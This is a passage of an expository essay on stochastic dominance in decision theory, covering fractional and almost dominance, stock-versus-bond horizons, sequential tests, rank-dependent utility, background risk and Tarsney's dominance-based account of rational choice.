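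The choice of γ is again a judgement about preferences. *Fractional Degree Stochastic Dominance* makes its own parameter easier to interpret by tying it to a benchmark person, and everyone in the set is at least as risk-averse as that person. Xie, Sun and Zou (2026), in *Asymptotic fractional-order stochastic dominance with bounded relative risk aversion*, use a parameter ℓ and the benchmark utility x^(1/ℓ). At ℓ = 1/2 this is x², the utility of the risk-seeking person who preferred the flip for 20 or 70 to the flip for 40 or 60. So the safer flip does not dominate at ℓ = 1/2, even though it dominates at γ = 1/2. The adviser therefore has to choose how to measure risk-seeking as well as how much of it to allow.

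For lognormal returns, whose logarithms are normally distributed with mean μ and variance σ², Xie and colleagues reduce their rule to two comparisons. To dominate G, F must have a σ² no larger than G's and a value of μ + σ²/(2ℓ) at least as large as G's. In their example, an asset with μ = 3.01 and σ² = 0.10 dominates one with μ = 3 and σ² = 0.11 when ℓ is at least 1/2.

### Stocks and bonds over long horizons

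Financial advisers often tell young people to hold mostly stocks and to move into bonds as they age. Ordinary dominance doesn't support this advice, because the worst outcome for stocks is below the worst outcome for bonds over any number of years.

Leshno and Levy illustrate the problem with invented returns. Stocks earn 5 per cent with probability 0.1 and 12 per cent otherwise, while bonds earn 7 per cent with probability 0.4 and 9 per cent otherwise. Their rule for almost first-order dominance depends on the share of the total area between the CDFs where the CDF for stocks is higher. With these probabilities, the share is about 5.7 per cent after one year and 0.6 per cent after two. (Leshno and Levy's table gives 9.5 and 6.3 per cent, which the stated probabilities do not produce.) As the share falls, stocks almost dominate bonds at smaller values of ε.

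In *Bonds versus stocks*, Bali, Demirtas and colleagues (2009) applied almost dominance to real portfolios using US data. They concluded that it "unambiguously" supports a higher ratio of stocks to bonds at long horizons, which mean–variance rules and ordinary dominance had failed to explain.

*Almost Stochastic Dominance and stocks for the long run* (2009), published five months earlier, had already disputed this conclusion. It argued that the criterion does not necessarily favour stocks in the long run, and that people with standard preferences may choose stocks for short horizons and bonds for long ones. A falling ε is weaker evidence than it seems, because the range of possible final wealth widens with the horizon. Marginal utility varies more over a wider range, so a given investor may still fall outside the set that a smaller ε admits. Leshno and Levy note that an investor with constant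 relative risk aversion, whose attitude to percentage gains and losses does not depend on wealth, makes the same choice at every horizon when returns are independent from year to year. They treat this investor as extreme, but that excludes a standard model of the people the advice is for.

More recent work disputes the advice itself. Anarkulova, Cederburg and O'Doherty (2024), in *Beyond the Status Quo*, modelled saving and retirement over a lifetime and found that a constant mix of 33 per cent domestic and 67 per cent international stocks, with no bonds at any age, did far better than strategies that reduce stocks with age. If they are right, the usual advice is mistaken, and so a criterion that justifies it supports the wrong strategy.

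### Inferring dominance from samples

The adviser rarely knows the distributions and has to estimate them from past outcomes. This is a problem because the criterion depends heavily on the worst outcome, and she has the least data on rare outcomes. If she observes 100 plays of the gamble that pays 2 or a million, there is a 37 per cent chance that she never sees a 2, in which case the gamble appears to pay a million every time and to dominate a sure 3. If the bad outcome has a probability of one in 10,000, she will miss it about 90 per cent of the time even if she observes 1,000 plays.

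A common kind of test starts from the hypothesis that X dominates Y and looks for evidence against it. Rejecting the hypothesis shows that at least one person in the relevant set prefers Y, but not that Y dominates X, since the two may be unranked. Failing to reject it doesn't show that X dominates Y, because the sample may be too small. Confirming dominance is harder, since T starts at zero for every pair of gambles and stays close to zero just above the lowest outcome, where a tiny estimation error can change its sign.

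Statisticians can estimate how badly dominance fails instead of only testing whether it holds. *Almost Dominance* (2023) defines a coefficient that gives every ε at which one gamble almost dominates another, and *Tests for almost stochastic dominance* (2024) studies the relative area of violation statistically. A small violation then doesn't overturn the ranking, but the estimate still can't account for a loss that never occurred in the sample.

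Repeated testing causes a separate problem. Classical tests assume a sample size fixed in advance, so an adviser who tests again every month and stops at the first rejection will reject true hypotheses too often. Arnold, Choe and colleagues (2026), in *Betting on Bets*, devised tests that remain valid however often she looks. For first-order dominance, a sceptic starts with one unit of money and repeatedly bets against the claim that X dominates Y. At a threshold z, she stakes a fraction λ of her money, which each new pair of outcomes multiplies by

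1 + λ[1(X ≤ z) − 1(Y ≤ z)],

where 1(·) equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. She wins when X falls at or below z and Y does not. If X really dominates Y, she can't expect to make money at any threshold, and the probability that her wealth ever reaches 20 is at most 5 per cent. She can therefore reject the claim as soon as it does.

In simulations with continuous monitoring, three classical tests soon exceeded their nominal 5 per cent error rate, while the betting test stayed within it. If the bets are spread over many thresholds, and money is moved towards those where the claim looks weakest, the test eventually rejects any false claim of first-order dominance. Arnold and colleagues extend this guarantee to second-order dominance when outcomes have a finite lower bound. The return on a share has one because its buyer can't lose more than the price. They only sketch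 how to confirm dominance, which requires further conditions.

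## Whether dominance should guide choice when other risks are present

The adviser has used dominance to predict what clients who maximise expected utility would choose. Philosophers also treat it as a norm that every rational person should follow, whether or not they maximise expected utility. First-order dominance has a much stronger claim to be such a norm than second-order dominance, which rests on further assumptions about what people value.

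### What each order assumes

Suppose one ticket pays 1 if a fair coin lands heads, and another pays 2 if it lands tails. The tails ticket isn't certain to do better, since it pays nothing on heads. But it has the same probabilities as a ticket that pays 2 on heads, which always does at least as well as the ticket that pays 1. Russell, in *Fixing Stochastic Dominance*, derives the first-order norm from two principles: gambles with the same probabilities of the same outcomes are equally good, and a gamble that is certain to turn out at least as well as another is at least as good. When outcomes are numbers and F first-order dominates G, there is always a pair of gambles, one with F's probabilities and one with G's, such that the first is certain to turn out at least as well as the second.

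Neither principle depends on how much better one outcome is than another, so first-order dominance needs only an ordering of outcomes. Second-order dominance also needs a scale on which differences between outcomes have meaning. Suppose the outcomes are the side lengths, in metres, of a square field. Measured by length, the coin flip for 40 or 60 dominates the flip for 20 or 80. Measured by area, the outcomes are 1,600 or 3,600 against 400 or 6,400, and the first flip no longer dominates because its mean is lower. Changing the scale's unit or zero point, as in converting Celsius to Fahrenheit, doesn't affect second-order dominance, but a nonlinear change, such as squaring, can.

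Even on an agreed scale, second-order dominance constrains only people who are risk-averse or risk-neutral on that scale. The person with utility x², who preferred the flip for 20 or 80, violates neither of Russell's principles.

### Risk aversion outside expected utility

People can dislike risk for different reasons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) describes two coffee drinkers who both prefer one cup to a coin flip for zero or two. One can't tolerate a second cup, while the other enjoys every cup as much as the last but would give up a guaranteed minimum only for the chance of a very large gain. Expected-utility theory has to represent both with a concave utility function.

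Lara Buchak's risk-weighted expected utility, a relative of the rank-dependent utility that John Quiggin proposed in 1982, separates the two reasons. Sort the outcomes from worst to best, x₁ to xₙ, and let pᵢ be the probability of getting at least xᵢ. The value of the gamble is

u(x₁) + Σᵢ₌₂ⁿ r(pᵢ)[u(xᵢ) − u(xᵢ₋₁)],

where the risk function r never decreases and runs from r(0) = 0 to r(1) = 1. With r(p) = p, this is expected utility. With r(p) = p² and u(x) = x, the flip for 40 or 60 is worth 40 + ¼ × 20 = 45 and the flip for 20 or 80 is worth 20 + ¼ × 60 = 35. This person prefers the safer flip even though each unit of money is worth the same to them.

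The theory also allows the common preferences in the Allais paradox, which expected utility rules out. Most people prefer a 10 per cent chance of $5 million to an 11 per cent chance of $1 million. Most also prefer a sure $1 million to a gamble that pays $1 million with probability 0.89, $5 million with probability 0.1 and nothing otherwise. Someone with u(x) = √x and r(p) = p² has both preferences.

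Everyone with such a value function respects first-order dominance, because raising the chance of getting at least xᵢ never lowers the value. According to *Prudence and higher-order risk attitudes in the rank-dependent utility model* (2024), when u and r are differentiable, they also respect second-order dominance exactly when u is concave and r is convex. We can see why this is enough by starting with u(x) = x. A convex r gives more weight to lower quantiles, so the value is a mixture of averages over the worst share t of cases, for various t. If F second-order dominates G, F's average is at least as high as G's for every t. With any concave u, F still second-order dominates G when outcomes are measured in utility, because any increasing concave function of u is also an increasing concave function of money.

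A convex r can't always offset a convex u. Someone with r(p) = p² and u(x) = x² prefers a coin flip for 40 or 60, which they value at 2,100, to one for 20 or 80, which they value at 1,900. But if a gamble pays 100 with probability 0.9 and 50 otherwise, replacing the 50 with a coin flip for 20 or 80 raises the gamble's value to this person from 8,575 to 8,731.

The adviser's recommendation therefore reaches beyond expected-utility maximisers. It covers the person with the Allais preferences above, whose u is concave and r convex.

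### How independent noise ranks gambles

A client choosing between two investments also faces risks to their job, house and health, and these can change how the investments compare.

Adding the same independent noise Z to two gambles preserves any dominance ranking between them. If Z equals z, a person with utility u(x) chooses as if their utility were u(x + z), which is increasing if u is increasing and concave if u is concave. They therefore find the dominant gamble at least as good for every z, so they also find it at least as good before they know z.

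Adding independent noise to two gambles can also create a ranking between them. Pomatto, Strack and Tamuz proved in *Stochastic Dominance Under Independent Noise* that if X has a higher mean than Y, some independent Z makes X + Z first-order dominate Y + Z. If the means are equal and X has the lower variance, some Z makes X + Z second-order dominate Y + Z. Suitable noise would therefore rank gamble A above gamble B, although the integral test left them unranked.

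For the first-order theorem, the gap between the two CDFs at s after adding noise is

∫ [F_Y(t) − F_X(t)] f_Z(s − t) dt,

where f_Z is the density of the noise. Without f_Z, the integral equals the mean of X minus the mean of Y, which is positive. If f_Z is nearly constant over the range where the original CDFs differ, the integral stays positive. The hard part is to achieve this at every s, including far out in the tails.

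Suppose X wins $12 or loses $10 with equal chances, and the alternative is to do nothing. Normal noise cannot make X dominate doing nothing. Far enough down the left tail of a normal distribution, a $10 loss more than doubles the probability of ending below a given level. Since X loses $10 half the time, accepting it makes the very worst results more likely. The noise therefore needs thicker tails. For this gamble, Pomatto and his co-authors use a mixture with a weight of 0.99 on a normal distribution with a standard deviation of $3,500 and 0.01 on a thick-tailed component. The mixture's standard deviation is $3,525.

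Much less noise is enough if it has a simpler shape. Mu, Pomatto and colleagues (2024), in *Background Risk and Small-Stakes Risk Aversion*, compare the riskiness of a gamble with the thickness of the left tail of the noise. For Laplace noise, whose density falls exponentially on both sides of a peak at a rate 1/λ, their condition is

E[e^(−X/λ)] ≤ 1.

The left-hand side is the factor by which accepting X multiplies the chance of ending below a level far down the left tail. If that factor is at most 1 and X has a positive mean, accepting X first-order dominates refusing it. The gamble that wins $12 or loses $10 meets this condition when the noise has a standard deviation of about $85.

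For an even chance of winning $11 or losing $10, Mu and colleagues calculate that $156 of Laplace noise or $200 of logistic noise is enough. The required amounts grow in proportion to the stakes. Normal noise also works if the person's wealth can't fall below some floor, but it takes more, such as $3,318 for someone with an average wealth of $100,000 and a floor of zero.

Real risks are often larger than this. A $100,000 holding in a share index fund has a daily standard deviation of about $1,000. Yet in an earlier survey that Mu and colleagues cite, 71 per cent of clients of a US bank, whose median wealth exceeded $10 million, refused a hypothetical even chance of winning $550 or losing $500. If they faced enough independent risk and took it into account, refusing meant choosing a first-order dominated option. Rank-dependent utility can't explain the refusal either, since it respects first-order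 dominance. The remaining explanation is narrow framing, which means judging the gamble as if it were the only risk.

If the stakes are small and independent of a client's other risks, the adviser can therefore recommend the gamble with the higher mean without knowing much about the client's attitude to risk. But most investments are not independent, because a new share tends to fall when the client's other shares do.

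Judging gambles separately also makes it hard to respect dominance. Suppose a person's certainty equivalent for two independent gambles together is always the sum of the certainty equivalents for each. Pomatto, Strack and Tamuz show that if this person never prefers a mean-preserving spread, the certainty equivalent must be the mean minus k times the variance, for some k ≥ 0. With k = 0.02, the person would refuse the free lottery ticket from earlier, which has mean 1 and variance 99, because its certainty equivalent would be −0.98. If the person also respects first-order dominance, k must be zero. Both results require the person to have a certainty equivalent for every gamble whose moments are all finite, including thick-tailed ones.

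### Dominance as a complete theory of choice

The philosopher Christian Tarsney proposes that an option is rationally permissible if and only if no alternative first-order dominates it. This looks far too weak. It seems to permit either accepting or refusing a gamble with an even chance of saving two lives or causing one death, because accepting offers the only chance of saving anyone but also carries the only risk of causing a death.

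Tarsney answers that people who care about the total value in the world are deeply uncertain about how much there already is, and this background uncertainty serves as Z. For any total x, accepting the gamble raises the result from below x to at least x if it saves two lives and the background falls within the two units below x. It does the reverse if it causes a death and the background falls within the one unit above x. The helpful interval is twice as long, so if the density of the background never changes by more than a factor of two over three units, accepting raises the chance of reaching any given total, and the theory requires it.

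The same reasoning supports many of the same choices as expected-value maximisation, without assuming it. Suppose the background is a Laplace distribution with 95 per cent of its probability within 500 lives of the centre. A gamble causes one death with probability 1/2, saves two lives with probability p and otherwise does nothing. It has a positive mean when p exceeds 0.25. With this background, it first-order dominates doing nothing when p exceeds about 0.2523.

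If success instead saves 2,000 lives, the mean is positive once p exceeds 0.00025, but dominance requires a p of about 0.0030, more than ten times as much. Raising the prize further barely lowers this threshold, because a success with probability p can't raise the chance of reaching any total by more than p. That increase has to make up for the harm from the possible death, which doesn't shrink as the prize grows. Below the threshold, the theory permits the gamble but doesn't require it, however large the prize.

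How much this protects people from long shots depends on the spread of the background. In a choice between saving s lives for certain and a long shot at saving an enormous number, the threshold probability is roughly s divided by the interquartile range, the width of the middle half of the distribution. Tarsney puts this range at a billion lives or more because so little is known about the universe's size and inhabitants. With s = 10, the threshold is then about one in 100 million or less. A one-in-a-million chance, which many people would ignore, is above that threshold and so becomes compulsory if the prize is large enough. According to *Layman’s Summary of Resolving Pascallian Decision Problems with Stochastic Dominance*, the gamble is then better "across the board" than the supposed guarantee.

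### What second-order dominance would add

Tarsney's argument uses only the first-order relation. If it used the second-order relation instead, an option would be permissible if and only if no alternative second-order dominated it. Without background uncertainty, this rule would forbid choosing a 1 per cent chance of saving 1,001 lives over saving 1,000 for certain, a choice the first-order rule permits. But it would still allow someone to prefer a 51 per cent chance of saving ten lives to a 50 per cent chance of saving 1,000, because the first gamble has a slightly lower chance of saving nobody.

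With the Laplace background above, the values of p at which one option dominates the other are approximately:

| Lives saved by a success | Doing nothing dominates, first-order | Doing nothing dominates, second-order | The gamble dominates, either order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | p ≤ 0.2478 | p ≤ 0.25 | p ≥ 0.2523 |
| 2,000 | p ≤ 0.00000002 | p ≤ 0.00025 | p ≥ 0.0030 |

The second-order rule forbids every gamble whose mean is zero or less, since such a gamble adds noise to the background without raising its mean. This matters most for long shots. For example, the second-order rule forbids taking a 50 per cent risk of causing a death for a one-in-a-million chance of saving 2,000 people, which the first-order rule permits. But the second-order rule never requires a long shot at a lower p than the first-order rule does. Far down an exponential tail, the expected shortfall is proportional to the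 probability of falling short, so both rules impose the same condition.

The extra prohibitions rest on the assumptions that the value of lives has a meaningful scale and that nobody may be risk-seeking on it. Russell's two principles support neither assumption. The second-order rule also cannot be applied where outcomes have only ranks, such as third-best or fourth-best, whereas the first-order rule still can.

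### Objections to relying on the background

Tarsney uses a story to answer the objection that it seems odd for a rescuer's duty to take a risk to depend on the number of beings in distant galaxies whom the rescuer can't affect. Methuselah, the only sentient being in his universe, can choose between a certain 100 years of happy life and a 10 per cent chance of 1,500 years, with no years otherwise. Either choice seems reasonable. But suppose a box will afterwards add or subtract a random number of years, drawn from a Laplace distribution with λ = 10,000. Choosing the 100 years then no longer guarantees them. It gives him a 50 per cent chance of ending with at least 100, compared with about 50.2 per cent if he gambles. The gamble also gives him a better chance of reaching any other total.

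This reply works for anyone who cares about the total. Many donors care instead about the difference they make, and Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues (2022), in *On the desire to make a difference*, show where that leads when combined with risk aversion. Suppose that, if the donor does nothing, the goodness of the world will be 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. Option P makes it 20 or 10, and option Q makes it 10 or 20 + x, where x is a small positive number. P adds 10 for certain, while Q adds either nothing or 20 + x, so a donor who is risk-averse about their own contribution prefers P. But the world ends up at 10 or 20 under P and at 10 or 20 + x under Q, so Q first-order dominates. With the square root of the difference as utility, the donor makes this mistake for any x below 20. (Greaves and colleagues give 2.5, but ½√(20 + x) reaches √10 only at x = 20.)

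Two such donors can also defeat their common purpose. Each can either save two lives and cause a small harm, or take a gamble that saves four lives or none. If the gambles are perfectly anticorrelated, so that exactly one succeeds, two donors who gamble save four lives without the harm, yet each prefers the safe option. Greaves and colleagues conclude that these preferences can't express pure benevolence, but they don't call them immoral. Risk aversion about the total goodness of the world doesn't conflict with dominance.

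Another objection is that the theory permits too much when there is no background uncertainty. Sempere (2022), in *Infinite Ethics 101*, calls it "absurd" to leave options unranked whenever neither dominates, and would keep dominance as a backup for when expected values fail. They fail in the St Petersburg game, whose prize starts at 2 and doubles each time a fair coin lands tails, until the first heads ends the game. This game and a version that pays 1 more whatever the outcome both have infinite means, but the improved version first-order dominates the original.

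Tarsney can reply that the axioms of expected utility are just as permissive about any single choice between two options, since they allow either one unless the other first-order dominates it. But the axioms do constrain choices taken together, and on this point Sempere's argument is stronger. Suppose someone swaps a flip for +10 or −10 for a sure −1, and later swaps that for a flip for +8 or −12. Neither swap is to a dominated option, but the person ends up with the original flip with 2 less on each outcome. Nobody who maximises the expectation of one fixed utility function would make both swaps. Background uncertainty rules out the sequence only if it is large enough relative to the stakes.

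A further difficulty is that nobody has precise probabilities for the total value in the universe. Often this is harmless, because the result is the same under many distributions. For the even chance of saving two lives or causing one death, accepting dominates under every Laplace background with λ above about 2.1 lives, so it doesn't matter whether the right figure is a billion or a trillion. But suppose a person's evidence supports a set of distributions that includes a normal one, under which accepting doesn't dominate. The rule of maximality, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes for expected utility, permits an option unless some alternative is better under every distribution in the set. Applied to dominance, this rule would permit both accepting and declining.

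Tarsney argues that anyone unsure which distribution is right should average them, and the average keeps the thickest tail among them. But averaging requires a probability for each distribution, which a person with imprecise probabilities lacks. The objection therefore succeeds against people who can't rule out thin tails, and also when the probability of a long shot is so vague that it might lie on either side of the threshold.

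The usual definition of first-order dominance fails when some outcomes are incomparable. In Russell's example, a writer wants good coffee and a calm room, and having only one is neither better than, worse than, nor exactly as good as having only the other. The first café offers both with probability 2/3 and is otherwise closed, which would ruin the day. The second is equally likely to offer both, only the coffee, or only the calm. For every outcome, the first café is at least as likely as the second to provide something at least as good, so it dominates by the usual definition. Yet if a ruined day is bad enough, the first café is the worse choice.

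Russell repairs the definition by returning to the pairing of outcomes. F dominates G only if we can pair their outcomes, keeping each gamble's probabilities, so that F's outcome is always at least as good as G's. The unreliable café fails because nothing at the other café is as bad as finding the door closed. For amounts of money or numbers of lives, the repaired definition agrees with the usual one, and Tarsney's results stand. The repaired definition also preserves one of his arguments for using dominance with incomparable values. A coin flip between slightly improved versions of two incomparable prizes is better than a flip between the originals, because we can pair each prize with its improved version.
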